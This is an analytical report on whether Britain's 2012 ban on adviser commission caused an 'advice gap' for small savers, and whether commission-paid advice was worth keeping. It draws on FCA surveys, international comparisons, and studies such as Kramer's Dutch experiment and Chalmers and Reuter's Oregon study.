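Towers Watson's *Advice Gap Analysis* (2014), which the FCA commissioned for its first review of the reform, looked for a shortage of advisers. The consultants worked in four steps:

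1. They took ten groups of consumers that the FCA had already defined and scored each group on age, income, wealth, the complexity of its finances and its attitude to advice.
2. They used the scores to estimate how many people in each group would seek advice, which gave 3.4 million new cases and 2.8 million continuing ones a year.
3. They allowed four or eight hours for a new case and one or three for a continuing one, depending on how full the advice was. The total was about 20.6 million hours.
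4. They divided this by the 906 hours a year that an adviser has for giving advice and allowed for part-time work, which gave a need for about 25,000 advisers.

About 30,000 advisers were working at the time, 5,000 more than Towers Watson estimated were needed. It chose assumptions that would tend to overstate demand, and found a shortage only when it changed several of them at once. Europe Economics similarly found in its 2014 review "little evidence that the availability of advice has reduced significantly", as International Adviser reported, and noted that advisers could still take on more clients.

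But Towers Watson based its estimate of demand on investments bought through advisers in 2013, the first year of the ban. Those sales left out anyone the new fees had already put off, so the method could not detect the loss that critics of the ban feared most. Towers Watson acknowledged that demand might be higher if advice were cheaper and people understood its value better. It also thought that advisers' time might not be going where it was needed. Spare time does little for people with small savings if advisers only take wealthier clients. About 17% of new cases, or 580,000 a year, came from three groups that firms would struggle to serve at a profit.

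In its 2020 evaluation, the FCA found that 8.4 million adults with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal support in the past year, meaning neither regulated advice nor guidance from a professional source. That was 54% of adults with that much to invest. The FCA chose £10,000 because people with more than that would generally benefit from at least considering investment. It accepted that not all of the 8.4 million needed or wanted help.

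The 2024 survey found that 15.8 million adults "may have a need for support", up from 8.4 million in 2020, but most of the increase comes from a broader definition. The 2024 figure includes people who used guidance but took no advice, and people with £10,000 or more in a pension that they plan to draw on within two years. On the same definition, the 2020 figure would have been about 13 million.

The group in the "gap" has grown even though more people take advice. The proportion of adults with £10,000 or more rose from about 37% to 43% between 2017 and 2024, and the FCA has not raised the threshold with inflation. Some people have therefore entered the gap only because their savings have grown in cash terms.

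In its 2025 survey of firms, the FCA also described the roughly seven million adults with £10,000 or more in cash as evidence of an advice gap. That figure counts people by how much cash they hold, whether or not they received advice. A retired couple who keep £12,000 in cash for a new boiler and a car would count, even if an adviser helped them make that decision.

People in the industry sometimes use the broadest measure of the advice gap, which counts every adult who did not take advice. Rachael Griffin of the wealth manager Quilter said of the 8.6% who took advice that "this is the advice gap in action", Financial Planning Today reported. Taken literally, her remark would put about 49 million adults in the gap, including the 29% of adults with less than £1,000 to invest. She probably did not mean it literally, since she went on to speak of "millions".

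| Estimate | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Towers Watson, 2014 | Advisers needed, minus advisers working | No gap, 5,000 to spare |
| FCA, 2025 survey of firms | Adults with £10,000 or more in cash | About 7 million |
| FCA, 2020 evaluation | Adults with £10,000 or more to invest and no advice or formal guidance in a year | 8.4 million |
| FCA, 2024 survey | Adults with no advice in a year and £10,000 or more, either to invest or in a pension they will soon use | 15.8 million |
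| The 8.6% figure, taken literally | All adults who took no advice in a year | About 49 million |

These figures don't measure how many people cannot afford advice. The 15.8 million include many whom an adviser would gladly take on. Based on the wealth bands in the 2024 survey, more than a quarter of the group have at least £100,000. A little over half have less than £50,000, so most of these people are below or close to the £42,000 at which an average initial charge covers an adviser's cost of taking on a client.

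The FCA also asked this group why they had not used an adviser, and allowed more than one answer. About 60% said they did not need one or could decide for themselves, and 14%, or about 2.2 million people, gave a reason related to fees. Only 1%, perhaps 160,000 people, said they could not find an adviser willing or able to help. This understates how many people firms would turn away, because most of the group had never asked.

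## Did the commission ban cause the gap in advice?

The commission ban probably caused only a modest part of the advice gap. Most adults had no adviser even when commissions were allowed, and much of the cost of serving small savers comes from rules on the care advisers must take, which the ban did not create. But the ban also removed income that had paid for people to approach these savers, and there is little British evidence on how much that mattered.

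### Who goes without, and why

Europe Economics sorted people who might need investment advice by their reason for not having it. Some have money to invest but take no interest in investing. Others are interested but will not pay what full advice costs to provide. A few would pay but cannot find an adviser who will take them on. The numbers below come from market research Europe Economics collected, and the last column gives its own judgement.

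| Who goes without | Estimated number, 2013–14 | Did the reform add to it? |
|---|---|---|
| People with money who take no interest in investing | About 1.5 million | Hardly, unless the banks' departure counts |
| People who will not pay the full cost | 120,000 to 600,000 | Yes, but the way advisers charged limited the rise |
| People whom firms turn away | 60,000 refused in a year | Yes, but only slightly |

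Europe Economics did not count uninterested people as part of the gap, because they are not looking for advice. That choice is debatable, since a saver who has never thought of investing her £15,000 may lose more by going without advice than someone who has read about funds and decided not to pay. Europe Economics did accept that bank advisers had been good at prompting people like her. The research firm GfK found that slightly fewer existing investors opened new investments after the ban, and that the fall was mainly among those with £50,000 to £100,000. This is consistent with bank advisers having prompted people to invest, but does not prove it.

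The ban clearly affected people who were put off by the price, because it showed them what advice cost. But many advisers charged only if the client bought something. When NMG Consulting, another research firm, surveyed people who had considered an investment but not bought it, 72% said they had not paid a fee. Europe Economics also thought some of the people put off by the price faced a forced choice, because they would have paid for a simpler, cheaper service that hardly any firm sold.

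Critics of the ban worried most that firms would drop clients. In NMG's survey, 38% of advisers had stopped serving some existing clients because those clients might be unprofitable. NMG's data imply that about 310,000 clients lost their adviser this way in the year to early 2014, while advisers took on 820,000 clients. Europe Economics inferred that most of the dropped clients had found another adviser. They may have, but the 820,000 new clients could equally have been wealthier people. Even if many did find another adviser, 310,000 is a lot of people to lose one in a single year. It is about a tenth of the just over 3 million adults who took advice in 2017.

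### Why the banks left

Banks accounted for 58% of the fall in adviser numbers between 2011 and 2014, by Europe Economics' count, so whether the ban caused the gap in advice depends largely on why banks cut advisers. Europe Economics thought the reform was at most a partial and indirect cause. Barclays stopped giving advice in its branches in 2011, citing "a decline in commercial viability", and offered an online service instead. Lloyds kept advisers for customers with at least £100,000. HSBC closed its service tied to a limited range of products but expanded its independent advice, and Nationwide added advisers in 2012 before cutting back.

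If the commission ban alone had driven the banks out of advice, they would probably have behaved more alike. The regulator had also recently punished several of them for the way they sold investments, and fixing that would have cost money with or without the ban. The banks that Europe Economics interviewed said the reform had not directly caused their restructuring. Banks that disliked the rules had reason to blame them, so this denial carries some weight.

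Even so, "at most" seems too strong. Banks had sold a large share of the investment bonds that paid commission of up to 7.5%. After 2012 they would have had to agree a separate charge with each customer and could no longer subsidise advice from the profits on their own funds. They would probably have cut back anyway as customers moved online, but the loyalty rules removed the main way of paying for the advice that remained. The higher exam standard, a care rule, added to the cost of staying in the market.

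### Costs that would remain if commission returned

Firms spent about £1,000 on each new client in 2019, much of it on gathering information. The suitability report, which sets out a recommendation and the reasons for it, was probably an additional cost. Careful advice requires some of this spending, whoever pays for it. The duty to give suitable advice is also older than the ban, so it explains why small clients are expensive to advise better than it explains any change after 2012.

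The reform did add to these costs. From 2009 to 2012 the typical advice firm had one adviser for every other member of staff, but in 2013 it had three advisers for every four other staff. Firms told Europe Economics that they needed the extra people partly for compliance and partly to administer the new charges. Product companies had also cut back the training and paperwork they did for advisers, a benefit in kind that, like commission, had helped to pay for advice. The exam also affected the supply of advisers. In research from before the deadline, about 40% of advisers who planned to retire early in 2012 gave the new professional standards as their main reason.

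Firms also feared complaints. An unhappy client can go free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation. Firms told Europe Economics they could not be sure a simplified service would carry less liability than full advice, and without that assurance it might not be worth launching. Automation did not remove the worry, because one mistake in an algorithm could give many customers the same bad advice and leave a complete record of it.

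Firms fear complaints even though few clients take one to the Ombudsman. The FCA reported 1,635 new Ombudsman cases against advisers in 2019/20, when about 4.1 million adults had taken advice in the past year, or roughly one case for every 2,500 clients. But one upheld complaint can cost a firm far more than it ever earned from a small client, and firms have to insure against that. In *PFS response to FCA evaluation of RDR and FAMR* (2020), the head of the Personal Finance Society, a professional body for advisers, complained that this insurance was becoming more expensive and harder to get, and of "unsustainable increases in regulatory costs".

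If commission came back, firms would still face all these costs. They would have another way to cover them, though it would not always be enough. On a £15,000 investment, a 3% commission from a fund company would bring in £450 at the start and about £75 a year afterwards, so the adviser would need more than seven years to recover £1,000, even if the yearly service cost nothing. A bond paying 7.5% would bring in £1,125 straight away. This calculation is rough because it compares commission rates from 2012 with costs from 2019, but it suggests that commission made the smallest clients worth taking on mainly when advisers sold them the products that paid the most.

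| Cause of the gap | If commission returned |
|---|---|
| Gathering information and writing reports (care) | Stays |
| Complaints, liability and insurance (care) | Stays |
| Exams and training (care) | Stays |
| Weak price competition | Stays, with prices harder to see |
| Lack of interest in advice | Mostly stays, though sellers would again earn money by prompting people |
| A visible bill that the client has to approve | Goes |
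| Loss of cross-subsidy between clients | Partly reversed |

### Prices that hardly vary

Advisers compete little on price. In its 2020 evaluation, the FCA found that more than 80% of ongoing advice services charged one of three round percentages. Charges for one-off advice were a little more varied, with half of services at three price points and 38% charging exactly 3%. Competition can also lead firms to charge the same price, but more expensive services should then offer more. The FCA found no noticeable difference in features between ongoing services that charged 1% a year and those that charged 0.5%. On £150,000, those charges come to £1,500 and £750 a year.

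Charges did not fall as firms grew, and most firms said they lost fewer than 5% of their regular clients a year to rivals. Fewer than a quarter of firms strongly agreed that competitive pricing was key to winning and keeping clients.

It is less clear that weak competition keeps small savers out. A percentage charge already brings in less from them than it costs to serve them. If firms competed harder, they would probably first cut fees for wealthy clients, and so lose the surplus that might otherwise cover the cost of serving a few small ones. Competition would help small savers if it pushed firms to use the software that many already own but mostly ignore. The commission ban did not create weak competition, because before the ban, clients who believed that advice was free had even less reason to compare prices.

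### People who say they do not need advice

When the FCA asked people in 2020 why they had not taken advice, 67% of those who might have needed it said they did not need it or could decide for themselves, and 22% had not thought about it. About 15% mentioned an access problem, such as not knowing how to find a suitable adviser.

Automated advice is a useful check on these answers because it removes much of the cost. Firms charged on average about 0.8% a year for it, investments included, compared with 1.9% for advice from a person. Yet only 1.3% of adults had used such a service in the past year, and most of those users could have gone to a human adviser. Some people wanted to speak to somebody before committing their money, and others distrusted unfamiliar brands. A lower price evidently does not bring in many small savers by itself.

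People can be wrong about what they need. The FCA found that 37% of adults with more than £10,000 to invest held all of it in cash. In its example, £10,000 held in cash from 2008 to 2018 would have grown to £11,720, compared with £21,905 if invested. That decade began in a financial crisis, which makes shares look better than usual, but cash has returned less than shares over most long periods.

The ban may have removed the advisers who convinced people that they needed advice, although it did not create the belief that advice is unnecessary. Advisers had much more reason to approach a bank customer who had never thought about investing when they earned commission than they do when willing clients pay them. Some of the lack of demand that surveys record could therefore be an effect of the ban, but nobody has measured how much.

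### What British data cannot settle

The FCA's survey has no data from before the ban, but Europe Economics cites a rough estimate by the consultancy Fundscape that 10–13% of people used professional advice before the reform and 7–10% after it. A drop of three percentage points would be about 1.5 million adults, if the shares refer to adults. Before the ban, the accounting firm Deloitte forecast that up to 5.5 million people could lose advice or give it up, but it counted every sale by a bank adviser as advice.

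Even a better survey from 2011 would not show whether the ban caused the gap, because a fall in advice could also have come from the exam, the banks' departure or the start of automatic workplace pensions.

Protection insurance, which pays out on death, illness or loss of income, is a rough comparison because the FSA left commission on it legal. Only about 30% of people hold life insurance or income protection. If commission were enough to get help to everyone who needed it, one might expect more people to be covered.

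The comparison is weak, though. People can hold a policy without having taken advice, since they also buy cover online or get it through an employer. The 30% counts policies that people bought over decades, while the FCA's 8.6% counts advice in a single year. Somebody with no dependants may not need life insurance, so nobody knows what share of people should have it. Without commission, the 30% might have been half as high. At best, the comparison shows that most people can go without a product even when sellers earn commission on it.

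### Rules abroad

Other countries changed the rules in different combinations, which makes it easier to tell commission bans and care rules apart.

| Country | Rules on commission | Care and compliance rules | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Ban, including on mortgages, from 2013 | Held constant in the experiment below | Whether people choose advice |
| Australia | Ban on most new commission from 2013, and on older arrangements from 2021 | Best-interests duty, written advice documents, tougher exams and degrees | Adviser numbers and fees |
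| United States | No ban | Fiduciary duty, which combines loyalty and care | Quality of advice and sales of costly products |
| Israel | Cuts of different sizes in 2013 | No change studied | Fund charges and sales |

In Sokolinski's Israeli study, money flowed into the funds whose charges fell, so a rule on commission can also attract savers.

#### The Dutch experiment

The best evidence on the effect of a visible fee comes from Kramer's *The impact of the commission ban on financial advice seeking* (2018). In June 2017 he asked 1,174 heads of household, from a panel representative of the Dutch population, to imagine they needed a mortgage. They could have an adviser help them choose one or do the work themselves. A random half saw the price as Dutch customers had seen it before the ban, and the rest saw it as a fee.

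In one version, people in the commission group chose between an interest rate of 2.60% with advice and 2.51% without it. On a typical Dutch mortgage of €200,000, the extra 0.09 percentage points costs €180 in the first year and roughly €1,600 over ten years as the loan shrinks. People in the fee group chose between €2,150 with advice and €600 without, a difference of €1,550. Both groups therefore faced about the same price for advice, and the description of the adviser's work was identical. Kramer also varied the prices.

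| Share choosing advice | Price within the interest rate | Price as a fee |
|---|---|---|
| New mortgage, all prices | 67% | 55% |
| New mortgage, advice costs €1,050 extra | 65% | 62% |
| New mortgage, advice costs €1,800 extra | 66% | 52% |
| Refinancing, all prices | 66% | 45% |
| Refinancing, advice costs €1,050 extra | 63% | 52% |
| Refinancing, advice costs €1,800 extra | 66% | 37% |

Exams, reports and insurance bills were the same for both groups, so the fall comes entirely from how people pay. The fall is large, but its size depends on the price. For a new mortgage at the smallest price difference, the three-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance. When the cost was included in the interest rate, people hardly reacted to it.

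The share of people using advice fell most among those who scored highest on a test of financial knowledge, from 69% to 47%. Among those who scored lowest, it fell from 81% to 70%. Most of the people who gave up advice were therefore fairly well equipped to do without it, but about one in nine of the least knowledgeable people also gave it up. Kramer found this worrying, but noted that researchers still need to establish whether such people end up with worse mortgages.

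The Dutch figures probably overstate the effect of the British ban. The choices were hypothetical, and a Dutch client owes the fee even if she doesn't take out the mortgage, whereas many British advisers deduct theirs from the investment and collect nothing if the client doesn't invest. Kramer also reports that advice became cheaper after the Dutch ban, with a fee of about €2,200 replacing a mark-up that typically cost €3,000 or more. Real customers may therefore have been offered a better deal, and some may still have turned it down because they could see the price.

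#### Australia

Australia banned most commission on new investment advice in July 2013 and gave advisers a legal duty to act in clients' best interests. Adviser numbers peaked five or six years later and then fell by almost half, while fees nearly doubled.

| | Advisers | Median ongoing fee per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, 2018–19 | About 27,900 | About A$2,500 |
| 2022 | About 15,800 | A$3,529 |
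| 2026 | About 15,100 | A$4,837 |

The 2022 count comes from Money Management's *A spotlight on Australia's average financial adviser*, the 2022 fee from Professional Planner's *18 pc jump in ongoing advice fees significantly outpacing inflation* (2025), and the 2026 figures from selfmanagedsuper's *Practice profit on upward trend* (2026). All three use data from the research firm Adviser Ratings. In the five years to 2025, fees rose 67% while prices rose 20.5%.

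The timing suggests that the gap came mainly from events after the 2013 ban. A public inquiry into misconduct in banking and finance reported in 2019, the big banks sold or closed their advice businesses, and the government required advisers to pass an exam and, later, to hold approved qualifications. Commission also played some part. The law let advisers keep commission on products sold before the ban until January 2021, and that income stopped while advisers were leaving in large numbers. No study has separated the effects of these causes.

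Fees kept rising after advisers had nearly stopped leaving. Between 2022 and 2026 the number of advisers fell about 4%, while the median fee rose 37%. Money Management's *Balancing client fees and operating costs to avoid the '58% club'* attributes the increase to industry levies, technology, compliance work and education rules, all costs of care or supervision. It also quotes a researcher who thinks advisers have begun to charge what they believe they are worth. Both explanations are likely to be true. Firms have also become more profitable, selfmanagedsuper reports, which would not have happened if higher costs were the whole reason.

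About 1.92 million Australians, roughly 9% of adults, have an adviser, which is close to the British share. Their median portfolio is A$755,000. The FCA compared Australia with the much less regulated Swiss market and concluded that poor transparency can lead to high adviser charges in both, so strict rules cannot be the only reason advice costs so much.

In 2022 the Australian government ordered an official review, led by the lawyer Michelle Levy. She concluded that a large part of the population cannot get advice because of the cost, according to Matthew Bode's summary in *Quality of Advice Review* (2023). Her remedies dealt mostly with care and compliance rules. *Summary of Quality of Advice Review Final Report* (2023), by APESB, an Australian standards board for accountants, reports that she wanted advisers to provide written advice only if the client asked for it. She also proposed a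 duty based on fiduciary duty to replace the best-interests duty and the steps that advisers could follow to prove compliance.

Levy would have kept the existing exception that allows commission on life insurance, as Allens' *Quality of Advice Review final report* (2023) explains, but she did not propose bringing back commission on investments. An Australian adviser can earn 60% of the first year's premium on a life policy and 20% a year after that, and has to repay some of it if the client cancels within two years. Money Management's *Levy's QOA Review* says Levy saw benefits in these commissions but acknowledged that they could lead to lower-quality advice. Britain's decision to keep commission on protection insurance has the same weakness.

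#### The United States

American investment advisers have long owed clients a fiduciary duty. Brokers often do similar work, but state courts differ on whether they owe the same duty, and in many states they have faced a looser standard. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses those differences to study the duty's effects.

Bhattacharya and colleagues' model allows a duty to improve advice in two ways. It can raise fixed costs, such as legal staff and record-keeping, so that some firms leave the market. It can also raise the cost of giving bad advice, because a client who has been sold the wrong product can sue. An honest firm with few clients is hurt almost entirely by the first effect. The researchers found that both effects matter in practice, and when they simulated stricter versions of the duty, quality rose at every step. But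 as in Leland's model, average quality can keep rising while the market serves fewer people, so this result does not show that stricter duties leave access unharmed.

Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*. These are contracts in which an insurer invests a saver's money and can later pay an income. Insurers generally pay brokers more for selling expensive annuities. Sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the US Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers who advised on retirement savings to a fiduciary standard, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%.

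InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* reports that sales of all variable annuities fell by 19% over the year, from $32 billion a quarter to $26 billion. Some of that $6 billion drop may come from people who lost access to a broker, or who bought something better elsewhere, but the sales figures don't show how much came from each group. The fiduciary rule did not ban commission, and a court struck it down in 2018. Firms changed what they sold before they had to meet the full cost of complying, which suggests that pressure to be loyal to clients caused most of the change.

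A legal duty does not always change conduct. Boyson (2019) studied firms registered as both brokers and investment advisers, which owe the higher duty to some clients but not others. The firms did not seem to treat the two groups differently. Perhaps they already give every client the same service, or perhaps nobody enforces the duty strictly enough to affect them.

#### Comparing whole countries

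Sebastian, Noth and Grafe (2023), in *The Effect of Commission Bans on Household Wealth*, took data on 38 countries from 1997 to 2020 and estimated, in simplified form:

return = country effect + year effect + β × (ban in force) + controls + error

The country effect controls for permanent differences between countries, and the year effect controls for shocks such as the 2008 crisis. β is then the extra yearly return on invested wealth in countries with a ban. Sebastian and colleagues estimate it at 1.5 to 2 percentage points, enough to roughly double a household's wealth over 40 years.

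The supposed gain is hard to believe because the total cost of advised investing in the UK fell by about 0.3 points after the ban, so most of the gain would have to come from somewhere else. Only six countries in the data had a ban, and the bans differ. Norway's covered insurance brokers, for example. The study dates Australia's ban to 2019, six years after the ban stopped most new commission. The measure of wealth also includes pension funds and shares that many people hold without seeing an adviser.

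The study does not measure access to advice. If bans had cut off many people who then invested badly, one might expect lower returns in those countries, and there is no sign of that. But the estimate is so noisy that it could easily miss a loss confined to small savers, because they own little of the wealth.

### What industry and consumer bodies dispute

According to ThinkAdvisor's *Why a Fiduciary Duty Matters* (2016), the American brokers' trade association SIFMA said that a duty to act in clients' best interests would raise costs and deny smaller investors access to advice. The Consumer Federation of America and the Obama administration supported the duty anyway. Evidence from annuities supports the duty's backers on conflicts of interest, but the effect that Bhattacharya and colleagues found on fixed costs gives SIFMA's warning some basis.

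In Australia, Blake Briggs, chief executive of the Financial Services Council, an industry body, wrote that the existing rules caused "financial harm to millions of Australians" by making advice unaffordable. He dismissed fears of a return to conflicted advice as a "scare campaign". Those fears had some basis, because Levy's report accepted that commission on life insurance could make advice worse. In Germany, the fund industry doubts that clients gained anything from the British ban, while the consumer federation vzbv cites the regulator's praise for it.

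British industry and consumer bodies agree that many people go without the financial help they need. Research for the FCA's Practitioner Panel, which represents firms, found that the loss of advisers in the middle of the market had reduced access for ordinary savers, and that many less capable people no longer sought advice or invested. The Financial Services Consumer Panel also saw a large unmet need, but for a wider range of help that included simplified advice, generic guidance, and advice on protection and budgeting as well as investments. Firms mostly want lower costs and clearer limits on liability. The Consumer Panel complains that firms never built the cheaper services, and the FCA's findings about price competition support that complaint.

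## Was the advice that commissions paid for worth keeping?

Losing an adviser leaves a saver worse off only if the advice, after costs, was better than what she does without it. Defenders of commission can cite British research in which advised people ended up tens of thousands of pounds richer, while critics can cite an American retirement plan whose members would have done better in a default fund than with a broker. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared advice with different alternatives.

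### The £48,000 figure

*What it's worth* (2019), by the International Longevity Centre, a think tank, gives the best-known British estimate. It estimated that people who took professional advice between 2001 and 2006 had £47,706 more in pensions and financial assets by 2014–16 than similar people who took none. Those people took advice in the commission era, so the estimate covers the service that the ban ended. *Please advise me* (2025), by a working party of British actuaries, cites it as a sign of what people lose by going without advice.

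Royal London's *Financial advice provides £47,000 wealth uplift in a decade* (2019) reports that about £31,000 of the gain was in pensions and £16,000 in other financial wealth. Royal London, an insurer with a business that sells through advisers, asked the ILC to do the research. Less affluent people gained 35% in financial wealth, compared with 24% for the affluent. Advice also raised the chance of owning shares by about eight percentage points, which Royal London calls an important explanation for the gains.

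The weakness is in how the ILC matched people. It compared advised people in the government's Wealth and Assets Survey with unadvised people who looked similar. Suppose two women of 50 have the same salary, education and house. One is comfortable with shares and expects an inheritance, so she sees an adviser. The other dislikes risk, expects no inheritance and keeps her savings in cash. If the first is richer ten years later, the ILC would count the whole difference as an effect of advice.

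Newer research often has the same problem. The TIAA Institute, part of an American company that sells financial advice, surveyed 1,864 adults in October 2025 and matched them on age, gender, income, ethnicity and marital status. None of those traits shows who was already inclined to invest.

### Following the same people over time

FCA economists tried to do better with the same British survey. Capuano, Hainsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the advice gap*, followed 2,318 people from 2010 to 2020, of whom 540 first reported taking advice between 2012 and 2016. They compared changes in wealth instead of levels:

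effect = (advised after − advised before) − (unadvised after − unadvised before)

Wealth is measured in logarithms, so the estimated effect is roughly a percentage. If advised people's wealth grew by 30% while that of comparable unadvised people grew by 20%, the effect would be about 10%. Subtracting one group's growth from the other's removes any fixed difference between them, such as a lifelong taste for risk, but not a change that happens at about the time of the advice, such as the death of a wealthy parent.

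Two years after taking advice, people were 10.2% wealthier than the comparison group. By eight years the gap was 1.6%, and only the two-year gap was statistically significant. Inheritances probably explain a good part of the difference. After taking advice, 31% of the advised group inherited money, compared with 20% of the others, and their average inheritance was more than twice as large. Capuano and colleagues could adjust for whether somebody received a lump sum, but not for its size. When they left out people who had received inheritances, gifts or pension lump sums, they found no clear effect.

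Advice could still be useful, particularly to someone with a large inheritance, but the estimate is a poor guide to small savers. Only 69 of the 540 advised people had less than £100,000 in total wealth, including their homes. Most of the advised people took advice after the ban, so the result mainly concerns the service that replaced commission-paid advice.

### How much an adviser could cost and still be worth it

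The simplest argument for keeping conflicted advisers is that they moved people's savings from cash into investments. The FCA's example of £10,000 held in cash or invested from 2008 to 2018 implies returns of about 1.6% a year for cash and 8.2% for investments. If the second figure is before charges, an adviser would have wiped out the gain only by costing his client about 6.5% of her money every year, far more than any ordinary commission.

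The margin is much smaller in a normal decade. If shares beat cash by four percentage points a year and advised investing costs a total of 2.86% a year, as it did just before the ban, the client ends up 1.1 points ahead, or about £110 a year on £10,000. To get that gain, she has to risk losing money.

Cash is a realistic alternative for many people. The FCA found that 37% of adults with more than £10,000 to invest held all of it in cash, and another 18% held more than three quarters of it that way. Advisers seem to move people out of cash. *Financial Advice and Household Financial Portfolios* (Brown, Bucciol and colleagues, 2025) found that British households that took advice had a larger share of their wealth in shares and bonds, although households that already wanted shares may be more likely to seek advice.

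### A retirement plan that lost its brokers

The ideal experiment would take people who want an adviser and refuse one to a random half of them. *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (Chalmers and Reuter, 2020) studies something close to this in a retirement plan for staff of Oregon's public universities. The employer paid all the contributions, and each member chose a company to invest them. From 1996, members could choose a company whose brokers met them face to face, or others that left them to choose from a menu of funds.

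In November 2007 the plan closed the broker option to new members. New members could choose an existing company whose default was a money market fund, which is close to cash, or a new one whose default was a target-date fund. A target-date fund holds a mixture of shares and bonds and reduces the proportion of shares as the member nears retirement.

Members who wanted brokers tended to be younger, lower paid and less educated, so comparing them directly with their colleagues would have been misleading. Chalmers and Reuter instead used the choices of people who joined before the change to predict which later members would have wanted a broker. Many of these later members used a good default instead. Of those most likely to have wanted a broker, 47.5% put their money in a target-date fund, compared with 28.7% of those least likely to.

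In an earlier draft, Chalmers and Reuter (2018) reported what this meant for returns between 1999 and 2009:

| | Broker clients' actual portfolios | Target-date fund matched to each client's age |
|---|---|---|
| Average return after fees, per year | 1.85% | 4.83% |
| $10,000 after ten years at that rate | About $12,000 | About $16,000 |

Broker fees of 0.90% a year account for about a third of the gap. Some of the rest was luck, because the target-date funds took less market risk early in the period and more towards the end. After adjusting for risk, Chalmers and Reuter still found that broker clients trailed by 2.11 percentage points a year. Reuter (2015) testified to the US Department of Labor that clients' portfolios were heavily tilted towards the options paying the highest annual commissions.

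Yet the plan's earlier years provide some of the best evidence in favour of conflicted advice. Before target-date funds arrived, among people likely to want a broker, those who had one took more market risk than similar people who did not. Their portfolios had a beta 0.20 higher, so when the market rose by 10%, they rose by about two percentage points more. If shares beat cash by four or five points a year, that extra risk earns 0.8 to 1.0 points a year on average, roughly what the brokers charged.

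The effect of advice varied widely around that average. Broker clients' portfolios had a beta of about 0.85, so a member who would otherwise have left everything in the money market fund could expect to earn at least 3.4 percentage points a year more before costs. That member probably gained from using a biased broker, but one who would have picked reasonable funds without help almost certainly lost.

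University staff are not typical savers. In a later survey, about nine in ten answered all four basic finance questions correctly. The brokers also had little scope to persuade anyone to save more, whereas British advisers may have done so. The comparison with defaults still applies well to British pensions, because automatic enrolment has put many employees into a workplace scheme since 2012 without their having to choose one. Outside pensions, no default moves a saver's £15,000 out of a savings account, which leaves them in much the same position as an Oregon member whose only fallback was a money market fund.

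### Bad advice from sincere advisers

Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2012) sent auditors with ready-made portfolios to financial advisers and recorded the changes the advisers recommended. According to Chalmers and Reuter's summary, the recommendations favoured the advisers' own interests and rarely improved the portfolios. This is good evidence of bias, but the auditors recorded only recommendations, and a client's eventual wealth also depends on whether she would have invested at all without an adviser.

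Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2017) found that many advisers invested their own money in the same kind of expensive, actively managed funds that critics accuse them of pushing on clients. The advisers would have earned more, after fees and adjusting for risk, if they had held their clients' average portfolio. In related work on Canada with Foerster, the same researchers found that clients follow their advisers' recommendations, but that each adviser recommends much the same thing to everyone.

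An adviser who buys the expensive fund for himself probably believes in it and isn't recommending it just for the commission. A ban on commission wouldn't change that belief, so his clients would start paying a visible fee for the same bad recommendation. Better training might help, which is one reason the UK's harder exam could matter even if it raised costs. Advice that clients pay for directly can therefore still be bad. Years after the ban, the FCA's checks on pension transfers still found advice that appeared unsuitable.

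### Customers who think advice is free

In 2012, the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani modelled how product companies pay advisers and how customers respond. In their model, an adviser can investigate which product suits a customer, and a company can pay him commission when she buys. The outcome depends on whether she is wary.

A wary customer knows that the adviser has a stake in the sale, so she discounts his recommendation and won't accept an inflated price. The company therefore gains little from paying him to favour its product. Commission can even help her, because the adviser earns it only if he finds something she is willing to buy, which gives him a reason to learn what she needs. If commission were banned, he could put less effort into finding out.

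An unwary customer thinks the advice is unbiased and free, so the company can raise the product's price, give part of the increase to the adviser, and still make the sale. Advice may then become what Inderst and Ottaviani, quoted by Brown and colleagues, call "a curse rather than a blessing". Under a ban on commissions, the customer sees a price for the advice. She may refuse to pay it, and if the advice was costing her more than it was worth, she is better off without it. A ban can therefore reduce the number of people taking advice while benefiting those who stop.

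Real customers seem to be mostly unwary. When Chalmers and Reuter surveyed the Oregon members, only 23.1% of those still with the broker company agreed that they understood how much their adviser earned from their account. Participants in Kramer's Dutch experiment also hardly reacted to a cost built into an interest rate.

But unwary customers can still be better off with a biased adviser than with none. In Chang and Szydlowski's (2020) model, advised customers earn lower returns because the best-informed investors do without advice, so choosing conflicted advice may still be reasonable.

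### When a ban helps and when it hurts

Let v be what the advice is worth to a saver, compared with what she would otherwise do, and let h be its hidden cost. If a ban leads her to give up the advice, she loses v − h, so she is better off without it when h is larger than v.

Suppose 100 savers have £15,000 each and all accept advice while it looks free. The hidden cost is £1,125 over ten years, as in the fund-charge example at the start of this report. After a ban, the adviser charges £450 and half of the savers refuse to pay. His advice also becomes worth £300 more, because he no longer steers clients towards products that pay him. If investing beat cash by two percentage points a year and the balance stayed level, £15,000 would earn £3,000 more than cash over ten years. The other figures are invented.

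| | Savers who would otherwise use a cheap default fund | Savers who would otherwise stay in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Value of commission-paid advice | £300 | £3,000 |
| After the hidden cost of £1,125 | −£825 | £1,875 |
| Value of fee-paid advice | £600 | £3,300 |
| After the fee of £450 | £150 | £2,850 |
| All 100 savers before the ban | −£82,500 | £187,500 |
| All 100 savers after the ban, with 50 paying | £7,500 | £142,500 |

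The ban leaves the first group £90,000 better off. In the second group, the 50 who keep their adviser gain £975 each, but the 50 who do not lose £1,875 each, so the group is £45,000 worse off. The ban would have helped the second group overall if at least 66 of the 100 had paid to keep their adviser.

Both groups stopped taking advice, so a regulator cannot tell them apart by counting the people who stopped. It also has to know where their money went afterwards.

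### Comparing three options

To judge whether a ban harms a particular person, three amounts matter:

1. what conflicted help is worth to her, minus everything it costs, hidden or not;
2. what good help is worth to her, minus its price;
3. what she would get from the thing she would really do with neither, such as leaving the money in cash or accepting a default.

A client loses from the ban if commission-funded advice was worth more to her than what she ends up with instead, whether that is advice she pays a fee for or no advice. Chalmers and Reuter point out that unbiased advice always beats biased advice when everything else is equal. But everything else is not equal when the fee is visible, and people who won't pay it go without advice.

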